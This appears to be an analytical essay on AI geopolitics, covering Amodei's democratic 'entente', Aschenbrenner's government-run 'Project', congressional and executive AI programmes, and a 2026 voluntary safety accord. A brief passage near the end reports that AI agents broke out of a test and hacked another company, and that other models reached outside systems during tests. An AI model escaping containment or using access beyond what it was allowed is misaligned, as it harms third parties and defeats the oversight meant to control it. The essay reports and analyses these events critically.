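A government that accepted all five premises would still have to decide what to do if it won the race. Dario Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for accepting its terms. He calls this the "entente strategy". It goes further than building AGI first, because he hopes it will eventually persuade the coalition's rivals to stop competing.

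### What the entente would do

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei is optimistic that AI will improve health and reduce poverty, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace. AI can help both sides in a conflict, and autocrats would benefit from better surveillance and propaganda. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that autocracies cannot overpower them. He also wants democracies to be able to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries, which is a much larger aim than self-defence.

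The coalition would begin by securing its supply chain, scaling up its AI quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei wants a clear advantage but thinks that even a temporary one might be enough. The coalition would use this advantage to gain military superiority, which he calls the stick. As the carrot, it would offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete.

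Amodei thinks this could at best lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would lastingly have no serious rival, as when the Soviet Union collapsed. Tegmark, who thinks nobody would be able to control the AI, expects an "eternal 1984" instead.

Amodei compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Countries can also use such technology to develop weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Powerful AI would be even harder to divide into civilian and military parts, because a model that can design drugs can probably help to design weapons. The coalition could keep the weights and let other countries use its models over the internet, but those countries would then depend on the coalition for access.

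Amodei takes the plan's name and rough outline from a RAND paper that was still forthcoming when he wrote. Two months later, in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in advanced AI. Jason Matheny of RAND was one of the four authors.

The entente differs from other arrangements mainly in who makes the rules and what it asks of China.

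| Arrangement | Who makes the rules | What it asks of China |
|---|---|---|
| American hegemony | Washington | To accept American superiority |
| Ordinary alliance | The members, for their own defence | Not to attack them |
| Entente | The coalition, for every country that wants its AI | To stop competing with democracies, in return for the benefits |
| Treaty that includes China | All the parties, by negotiation | To keep limits that the United States also keeps |

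The distinction between the entente and hegemony is the hardest to maintain. American companies build all the leading models outside China, so Washington will make the coalition's rules unless the other members have a real say.

### How the plan changed

In January 2025, Amodei and Pottinger presented a more American version of the plan to the incoming Trump administration. They wrote that success could "extend American military pre-eminence", and that the terms the United States set for exports and security would define the market for AI chips. Countries that China might use to evade export controls could have American chips if they promised not to help Chinese AI and their data centres met verifiable security standards. The largest and most critical data centres would stay in the United States and its closest partners.

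Amodei and Pottinger still wanted free societies to set the norms for AI, but they did not ask the buyers of chips to promote democracy. A monarchy would have qualified to buy chips if it guarded them well. They expected countries to accept these terms because American chips were better than Huawei's and China seemed to have none to spare.

Later that month, after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that parity with China would not be enough. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If China could get the chips, the world would be bipolar. He doubted the balance would last, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China could not get them, the world would be unipolar,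 at least for a time, with powerful AI only in the United States and allied countries. They might then turn their lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI. He thought only well-enforced export controls could bring about the unipolar world.

So far neither description fits very well, because China is badly short of advanced chips but its models are only months behind. Amodei was writing about a level of AI that may not have arrived yet, so the contrast could still prove right.

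In a footnote to the same essay, Amodei wrote that the aim was to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that everyone, including people in authoritarian countries, should share AI's benefits in science and medicine. This is more generous than the October version, but it weakens the bargain. If China will get the benefits anyway, the coalition cannot offer them as a reward for giving up the competition.

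By January 2026, Amodei was also worried about what the coalition's own governments might do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compared AI-armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can turn against it. He added that the safeguards against this were already eroding in some democracies.

He proposed banning domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, but found it harder to set limits on autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, because democracies have legitimate uses for both. He most feared that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run an army of drones without anyone else's help. He also doubted that existing law would be enough. The American government could probably record every conversation in a public place without violating the constitution. Nobody could have made much use of so many recordings before, but AI could transcribe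 them and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

The same essay was more aggressive towards autocracies. Amodei argued that even a stable balance between AI-armed blocs would be bad, because each government could still repress its own people with little fear of revolt. He wanted the coalition to contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and he wanted democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade" those regimes from the inside.

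In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* came closest to a charter for the coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another, with enough drones, cyberdefences and classified compute for the whole coalition. They would also coordinate safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits faster (for instance by harmonising medicine approvals), and help one another through any employment crisis.

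Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, but it would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries willing to meet its standards. To benefit, a country would no longer have to support a campaign for democracy, as the 2024 plan required, but it would have to limit its own use of AI.

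### Who belongs and who decides

Amodei does not explain who would judge whether a country met the standards, how members would settle disagreements, or whether they could expel a member. These are large omissions because the coalition would control what he expects to be the main source of military and economic power.

A coalition limited to well-established democracies could apply its principles consistently, but it might lack minerals, electricity or factories. Admitting less democratic countries could secure these but would make it hard to call the group a coalition of democracies.

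The American government has already started a similar coalition, Pax Silica, to protect the supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals. By August 2026 about two dozen countries had joined, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). They included Japan, Australia and South Korea, but also Kazakhstan, which is not generally considered a democracy. Jacob Helberg, who said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, hosted the group's summit as an under secretary of state. The State Department had prepared a letter to the 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI in June, and planned to tell many countries to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's rival framework.

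Pax Silica is not Amodei's entente, and nothing in ChinaTechNews' account suggests that its members must limit their use of AI for repression. But Pax Silica does suggest how such a coalition might develop under pressure. Washington decides what countries must choose between, and a country's minerals or its willingness to side against China can matter more than how it treats its citizens.

Defenders can reply that successful alliances have rarely consisted only of democracies. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found NATO in 1949 and became a democracy in the 1970s. Amodei's June version also leaves room for countries that are not yet natural partners. This reply is reasonable as long as a country has to meet the standards before it gets the benefits. Once a government has a large data centre full of advanced chips, the coalition has much less to offer it in exchange for reform.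 Amodei warned in January that a non-democratic government could seize the data centres on its territory and use the AI running there for its own ends.

The plan also depends on countries wanting to join. A country that chose Chinese models today would be about seven months behind in AI, and it could download many of them free. The incentive to join is therefore fairly small, especially for a country that trades heavily with China. It would be larger if the gap were three years, which Amodei writes could leave a country like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

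Chips give the coalition more bargaining power than models do, because a country needs chips to run any model at scale, including a Chinese one. In January 2025, Amodei and Pottinger could find no noteworthy cluster of Huawei's AI chips outside China. If China still has few chips to export, its free models are a less complete alternative to what the coalition offers than they seem.

### Do allies get influence or only access?

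European governments have reason to ask what they would gain from the coalition besides permission to use American technology. In *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a RAND study, Giambertoni (2026) argues that European scepticism about depending on the United States is a legitimate response to "accumulated asymmetry" and is neither irrational nor hostile.

Amodei's promise that members would keep full authority over their own affairs does not remove this problem. A country can keep all its legal powers and still find it very hard to defy a supplier that can switch off the AI in its hospitals, factories and armed forces. Keeping the biggest data centres in the United States and its closest partners would protect them from Chinese spies but leave most members with no way to run the best models if Washington cut them off.

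Some allies have bargaining power because the plan to deny chips to China cannot work without them. The Netherlands is home to ASML, and Taiwan is home to TSMC. Such allies also bear some of the costs. Giambertoni considers the limits on ASML's sales to China necessary, but notes that they threaten the revenue that funds the company's research, and that American AI hardware also depends on this research.

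It would be fair to give such countries a vote on export policy, or a guaranteed share of compute that no other member could withdraw. The need for a vote became clearer in December 2025, when the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China. An ally that had given up its own sales to maintain a common front would have had good reason to object.

Allies without a company like ASML are in a weaker position. According to Giambertoni, the value of Europe's AI assets depends partly on whether the profits go to general-purpose or specialised models, and on how accessible the most advanced models become. If most of the profits go to general-purpose models and their owners restrict access, much of Europe will have little to trade.

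Defenders can cite nuclear deterrence as a precedent. Germany and Japan have relied on American nuclear weapons for decades without controlling them, and have generally preferred this to building their own or having no protection. Amodei and Pottinger make the same connection when they say that advanced AI should remain "under our security umbrella". Access alone might also be very valuable if AI cures diseases and makes countries much richer. But dependence on AI would affect far more of a country's life than dependence on nuclear protection does, including how its economy runs. Washington could also exploit that dependence in an ordinary trade dispute, where threatening to withdraw nuclear protection would seem absurd.

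### Would China accept the terms?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposed deal would at least promise China that the United States would not interfere in its affairs, but Amodei's original plan does not include that promise. In the same part of the October 2024 essay, Amodei hopes that democracies will provide information and AI services that autocracies cannot block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. The Chinese Communist Party would see Amodei's bargain as an offer of medicine and economic growth in return for losing power.

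The June 2026 version should be easier for Beijing to accept, because it asks members to reject AI-powered repression but not to hold elections. The Party would still have to give up methods it already uses to stay in power. It also can't know which version it would get. A Chinese official who read all of Amodei's essays would find a promise to share AI's benefits with everyone and, a year later, a proposal to weaken autocracies from within.

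Beijing may also reject any arrangement that makes its second place permanent. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to slow AI development on such terms, and that the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling trade to get a mutual deal. He is writing about the pace of AI development, but the objection applies even more strongly to a coalition that hopes to turn its lead into a lasting advantage.

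If China refused, it could respond while the coalition was still growing. Bauschard asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and the most worrying answer is a move against Taiwan, where the coalition gets its best chips. A blockade would hurt China too, but if Beijing were already cut off from those chips, it would lose less by stopping their production. It could also withhold critical minerals or build up its own bloc. Before the First World War, Britain, France and Russia thought of their entente as mainly defensive, but many German leaders saw it as an attempt to encircle Germany.

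One reply is that a coalition that grew slowly would never give China a clear moment to attack, because each new member would make only a small difference and war would always look worse than waiting. This is plausible if AI also improves gradually, but much less so if an intelligence explosion could give the coalition a decisive advantage within months, the scenario in which Amodei expects a lead to matter most.

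Another reply is that the plan does not need China's consent. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually, but he argues that even if some repressive regimes never joined, the coalition would put democracies in the strongest position to contain and outcompete them. That is probably true, and for many supporters it would be reason enough to pursue the plan. But if China stayed out, democracies would face a long standoff with a nuclear-armed rival, without the "eternal 1991" that made the original plan so attractive.

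### If a member turns authoritarian

Some members of a large coalition will probably become less democratic over time. Suppose it has 24 members, and that each independently has a 1% chance of turning authoritarian in any year. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is

1 − 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 91%.

At 0.1% a year it is still about 21%. These rates are invented, but they show that the coalition would need a procedure for suspending members, which Amodei's essays do not provide. The other members could probably cope with a small one by cutting off its chips and model access. They could not do this to the United States, which designs most of the chips and has the leading AI companies.

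The magazine Current Affairs objects that the danger is already present. It accuses Amodei of refining a terrible power and handing it to the American military under Trump, whom it calls an "unhinged imperialist billionaire". It also calls his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". That criticism is unfair, because his January essay also treats democracies with advanced AI as a threat. But he still wants to arm democracies, so his plan depends on whether anyone can enforce limits on what they do.

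His own company, Anthropic, tested this in 2026 when it sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

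In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation in August, calling it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court was considering a different law, and its majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

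The dispute does not prove that the Pentagon planned to spy on Americans or use autonomous weapons recklessly. A government can refuse a supplier's conditions because it believes elected officials should decide how the armed forces fight. This is a serious argument, since few people would want a missile manufacturer to choose the targets. Amodei accepts part of it, writing that AI is becoming too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

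The dispute does show that a company cannot be relied on to enforce the limits the entente needs. Anthropic had a strong bargaining position and asked for restrictions on only two uses, one of which its chief executive regards as a bright red line for any democracy. The government still refused, and then penalised the company. Independent courts gave Anthropic a chance to fight back that a Chinese company would not have had, but so far they have given it only a partial victory.

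The appeals court's reasoning should also matter to America's allies. If an American company's influence over the models it supplies is a security risk to the Pentagon, it is at least as great a risk to a foreign defence ministry that uses those models. An ally would have to trust both the company and the US government, which can put pressure on the company.

Amodei's main answer is to put the limits into law rather than rely on a contract. In his June essay, he proposes that autonomous weapons respond to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders, and that judges or a legal panel might control an off switch. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data for bulk analysis. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

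These proposals would address the abuses he fears better than a supplier's terms of service could. The off switch would be especially useful, because it would replace some of the protection that human soldiers provide when they refuse illegal orders. But Congress would have to pass the laws, presidents would have to obey them, and engineers would have to build weapons that reliably responded to a judge. A government that was already turning authoritarian would resist these safeguards, so they would have to be in place before it had the weapons.

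Defenders can also argue that a coalition is safer than a single dominant country because its members can restrain one another. This would be an advantage if several members had enough compute to run advanced AI without American permission. Giving them that compute would require spreading the largest data centres more widely than Amodei and Pottinger proposed, which would give Chinese spies more places to look for the weights.

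## The call for a government-backed AGI project

Dario Amodei expects private companies to build advanced AI within limits that governments set. A rival plan would put the American government in charge. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts a national effort that he calls "The Project", and in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund something similar. Both invite comparison with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. But a "Manhattan Project for AGI" could take several forms, which differ in who would control the result.

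### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who builds the AI | Who decides how to use it | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | Labs that the state has taken over | The government | American railways, 1917–1920 |
| Defence-contractor consortium | Companies working together under government contracts | The government, at least for the most advanced models | Boeing and Lockheed Martin's military aircraft |
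| Government funding and purchasing | Companies and national laboratories | Companies, except for what the government buys | The Energy Department's Genesis Mission |
| Private development under light oversight | Companies | Companies | The White House accord of September 2026 |

The biggest practical difference is between a consortium and ordinary purchasing. The government could order a consortium to delay a training run or forbid it to sell a model, but as a customer it could only switch to another supplier, which would matter much less to a company with millions of other customers.

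Aschenbrenner expects the project to be something like a consortium. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the government need not literally nationalise the labs, though he doesn't rule it out. The Pentagon might work with them as it does with Boeing, or the labs, the big cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture. He points out that private companies make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. Compared with that arrangement, his plan would give business an unusually large role.

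### What Aschenbrenner predicts

Aschenbrenner says his main claim about The Project is a prediction that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by "27/28". Elsewhere in the chapter he gives the start as late 2026, 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He predicts an intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030.

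Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the government to prepare sensibly for AGI. In early 2020 American officials ignored Covid for weeks, and then Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of national income almost at once. The response to the atomic bomb was slower. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about it in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and a full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner thinks the response to AI will follow the same pattern. Scientists and officials will gradually agree that AGI is near, and then something will frighten the government into acting. It could be an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems on its own, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs.

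His second claim is that, of the available options, The Project is "the only sane one". This doesn't follow from the prediction, because a government can predictably make a bad choice. He acknowledges that a project is inevitable but a good one is not. He links the two claims through timing. If the government is going to take over anyway, he would rather it did so a couple of years early, with time to secure the labs and choose competent leaders, than in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

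### Why he thinks there is no sane alternative

Aschenbrenner starts with the chain of command. He thinks superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that democracies were right to put such weapons under elected governments. A chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the American government. The company's employees could not prevent this by refusing to help, since AI would already be doing most of their jobs. He trusts the checks on government power, such as courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders, because these checks have lasted for centuries. He writes that the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

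He also believes that no private company could keep out Chinese spies, and that this alone would justify a government project.

His safety argument is about decisions that someone would have to make within days on bad evidence. In his example, tests of a model's alignment are ambiguous, and a three-month delay might clear them up. Then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and begun its own intelligence explosion. He thinks regulators who spend years writing standards could not handle this, and competing companies would be tempted to continue. A merged project could delay without an American rival overtaking it. Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race gives this some support, because disaster becomes less likely in the model when fewer teams compete.

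But the power to delay is useful only to a government that wants to delay. Aschenbrenner says the country will need the government "regardless of the Administration", and the current president said in September that the United States would not slow down. Anthropic has since decided on its own to postpone training its next model. It might not have been able to do so inside a merged project under this president. A merger makes it easier for a cautious government to delay, but it also prevents individual companies from delaying when the government is not cautious.

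Finally, Aschenbrenner wants the government to stabilise the world after the first superintelligence appears. It would pool the West's chips and scientists, protect data centres from attack, and strengthen defences against hacking and engineered diseases. It would also stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using their own superintelligence, and shut down any that escaped from another group's careless project.

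These are mostly jobs for a government, whoever builds the AI. They are a good reason for the government to have access to the best models and staff who can use them, but a weaker reason for it to run the labs, because an air force can defend a country with aircraft it did not design. The arguments from command and safety decisions support government control of the labs more strongly, since they concern what happens before a finished model exists.

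Aschenbrenner doesn't want the state to keep the technology for itself. He expects companies to develop civilian superintelligence once the dangerous period is over, much as Boeing built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used what it had learned in the 707, the airliner that opened the jet age. He admits he isn't confident the government would handle the safety decisions competently, and says hardly anyone has worked out how to organise such a project.

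### What the commission asked for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations. The first is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". All 12 members of the commission voted for the report as a whole.

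The commissioners asked for two specific measures. One was to give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress normally provides money one year at a time, but a company is more likely to build a huge data centre for a customer that can commit for longer.

The other was to have the secretary of defense give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's system for getting supplies quickly. A company that accepts a DX-rated order has to fill it before its lower-rated and ordinary commercial orders. The rating doesn't provide funding, although MeriTalk, which covers government technology, described it as giving AI programmes top funding. If the project needed a large share of Nvidia's chips, private labs outside it would have to wait. The rating would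 have less force abroad, because American priority orders don't bind the Taiwanese factories that make those chips.

The commissioners did not name an agency to lead the programme, estimate its cost or set a deadline, and their recommendation did not cover how anyone would control the AGI. Their recommendation on export controls is more detailed. For example, it would give officials 30 days to tell Congress about certain licences.

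Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios in February 2025 that the programme would have to use "contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project also relied on contracts with industry. Using contracts rules out outright nationalisation, but Kuiken's description would fit either a consortium under government command or a very large purchase.

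Kuiken seems to have assumed that the government would end up controlling AGI. When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of it, he answered that he would rather the American government had "this capability" than the Chinese government. He added that there were risks along the way and that "we're gonna have to confront those issues". His answer addresses which government should have AGI but gives no reason to think that either could control it. Contracts don't settle who would command it, either. The Pentagon and Anthropic had a contract and still ended up in court over who could limit the use of Claude.

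### What Congress did

The commission's ideas sometimes become bills or laws. Kuiken says in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that the proposal behind the BIOSECURE Act, a bill about Chinese biotechnology companies, came from the commission. Its AGI recommendation led to much less than the commission had asked for.

On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the Pentagon. That December Congress included a similar body in the annual defence policy act under a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer lead the committee, which must meet at least every three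 months.

Congress told the committee to write a policy on AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI. The committee's work includes studying whether commanders could override such systems and whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) explained before the act passed. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The section does not authorize the committee to build anything, and its mandate ends on 31 December 2027, in the middle of the period when Aschenbrenner expects The Project to begin.

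The commission's priorities have also changed. According to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, its top proposal in November 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, to bring together tools such as sanctions and export controls. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that he had become frustrated that mid-level officials in several departments were making these decisions, or failing to make them.

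### The Genesis Mission

The nearest thing to an official Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which Donald Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. He wrote in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) that America was in a race for global technology dominance and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He assigned the mission to the Energy Department, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories.

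The purpose is different, however. Trump ordered the department to connect its supercomputers, the government's large scientific datasets, and robotic laboratories into a single platform. Researchers would use it to train specialised scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The department had to choose at least 20 problems in areas such as nuclear fusion, critical materials and biotechnology, and try to have the platform working on one of them within 270 days. The order does not mention AGI or put the leading AI companies under government direction, and much of the work depends on money that Congress has yet to approve.

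The Genesis Mission had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is only the new federal term for AI.

Under the commission's plan, the government would pay AI companies, but many of those companies are contributing to Genesis. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. A month later, the industry total had reached $2.5 billion and about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The companies get new users and a good relationship with the government, and they keep control of their models.

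Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee has proposed capping Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar computing cluster would cost more than 2,000 times as much. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding". He also called the mission a decade-long endeavour, which is too slow for anyone who expects AGI to decide the balance of power by 2030.

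Genesis shares laboratories with the Manhattan Project and uses the language of a race, as the commission's proposal does, but in substance it is a research programme that uses AI. It could still speed up the materials science and chip design on which AGI depends, and its partnerships might be useful if a president later wanted a consortium.

### How well the Manhattan Project analogy fits

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on secrecy. The Manhattan Project was so secret that Congress as a whole knew nothing about it, and neither did Harry Truman while he was vice president. Aschenbrenner doesn't want to repeat that, and suggests that the Senate should confirm The Project's senior officials. He would still move the core researchers to a secure site, which would be hard to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing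 on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn that they must be working on a bomb. If several hundred of the best-known AI researchers disappeared from public view, it would be even easier to notice. Hiding the work would also achieve less now, because Chinese companies already know that advanced AI is possible and are only months behind.

The government was also the only possible customer for an atomic bomb. That gave it enormous power over its contractors, and patriotism also motivated them. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. AI companies, by contrast, have customers all over the world and investors who expect a return. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), in September 2026 Anthropic was laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking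 money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A government that wanted them to stop selling their best models would have to pay them a great deal or force them.

The bomb was also a clear goal. On 16 July 1945 the scientists tested one in New Mexico, and nobody could doubt the result. There is no equivalent test for AGI. The commission's muddled definition would let officials disagree about whether they had succeeded, which makes it hard to write a contract and even harder to decide when to stop. If the goal keeps moving from AGI to superintelligence, and then to a better superintelligence than China's, the project's leaders may never feel safe enough to slow down.

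The last difference is that there was no atomic bomb industry in 1942. The government had to build whole towns at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos. AGI already has an industry with its own data centres, researchers and models, so a government project would begin by taking over or reorganising what private companies have made. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at the valuations Basu reported would cost about $3.4 trillion, not counting any new data centres. Nationalisation would not be a cheap alternative, because the constitution requires the government to pay compensation for property it takes.

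Aschenbrenner's example of the B-29 is a better match here. Boeing was already an aircraft company when it built the bomber, and the programme cost more than the Manhattan Project. But the B-29 was a military aircraft from the start, whereas AI reached the public first. The government would be trying to reserve the most advanced versions of a technology that people already use at work.

Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, much as supporters of an AGI project fear that China will get AGI first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that the German programme was nowhere near a bomb. The project carried on, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience when the original reason disappeared. A crash programme acquires budgets, careers and new purposes, and it can continue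 after the fear that started it has gone. This should worry supporters of an AGI project, because if American officials are wrong about how hard China is racing, they may not stop when they find out.

### Retaliation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that an American project would assume that China would let it proceed. A state that saw its rival openly seeking dominance would have strong reason to stop it, first with cyberattacks on the data centres and perhaps eventually with missiles. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already discourages any country from seeking a monopoly.

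Private companies close to superintelligence might provoke the same response, so keeping the government out would not guarantee safety. A national project would still send a much clearer signal, because Beijing could no longer wonder whether American labs were mainly trying to sell software. It would also concentrate the most important people and machines in fewer places, making them easier for the Pentagon to guard but also easier for an enemy to target.

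### One project under one president

Aschenbrenner's argument against private control can also be made against government control. A president in charge of The Project would need as little cooperation from other people as a chief executive would. The president would also command the armed forces and the federal police, and no other organisation in the country would have a similarly powerful AI.

Aschenbrenner answers that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that nobody gives private companies nuclear weapons to prevent this. He is right that arming several billionaires would be a poor way to protect democracy. But nuclear weapons are nearly useless for ruling a country. A president can order a nuclear strike alone, but cannot use the warheads to find political opponents, censor newspapers or do the work of officials who have resigned. Superintelligence could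 do all three, and could also replace the officers Aschenbrenner relies on to disobey.

He does suggest some checks. Congress would have a say because it would have to fund the project, and allied countries would share in the work. His model for the alliance is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear research and promised not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. That precedent is not very encouraging, because the agreement was secret, and in 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know it existed, passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research. The checks he proposes would work only if the people meant to enforce them knew about them and could outlast a change of government.

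None of this makes a private monopoly safe. A company's board is easier to replace than a constitution, and voters cannot remove a chief executive. But The Project is more fairly compared with several competing companies under laws that the government enforces, where neither a president nor an executive has sole command. As Aschenbrenner points out, however, competitors find it hard to slow down together. Someone who fears losing control of AI more than a coup will therefore find The Project more attractive than someone with the opposite priorities, provided that they trust the people in charge to slow down when needed.

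### Is The Project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner writes that if a lab developed superintelligence tomorrow, "of course the Feds would step in". That is very likely true, but the government could step in by inspecting the lab, forbidding it to release the model, demanding exclusive use for a time, or writing a law. Governments have closely regulated nuclear power stations and airlines without designing the reactors or the aeroplanes. His argument for a government project therefore also requires that every smaller measure would fail, and his evidence for that is mainly his low opinion of regulation during an intelligence explosion.

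The White House's actions in 2026 are an early test. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported that on 2 June Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of certain advanced models before release. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, which was the kind of demonstration Aschenbrenner had described. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

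Trump's response came on 29 September. He and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies promised to set up:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training and afterwards. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack systems unintentionally.
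2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

None of those four layers puts a government official in charge of anything, and the accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu. David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start", though he also said "we can win safely", as quoted in Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The signatories acknowledged that laws or regulations might eventually follow.

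The accord is almost the opposite of The Project. Aschenbrenner had imagined that the labs would agree to merge in the same half-voluntary way they made safety promises to the White House in 2023. In September their leaders signed a voluntary document at the White House, but they promised to remain separate companies and supervise themselves.

| What Aschenbrenner expected | Position in early December 2026 |
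|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration of AI | It happened, in the form of AI agents hacking real systems |
| A fearful mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027 | Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI |
| A merger of the leading labs | Six companies have signed a voluntary accord and remain competitors |
| Trillions of dollars from Congress | Both chambers have rejected a request for $1.2 billion |
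| Core researchers at a secure site | No public sign of it |

His deadline is still one or two years away, so the prediction has not failed. His account of the atomic bomb also allows for a long period of government neglect. Two years passed between Einstein's letter and the full-scale effort, and an observer in mid-1941 might have concluded that little would happen. A worse incident, or proof that China had stolen an important model, could change minds in Washington within weeks.

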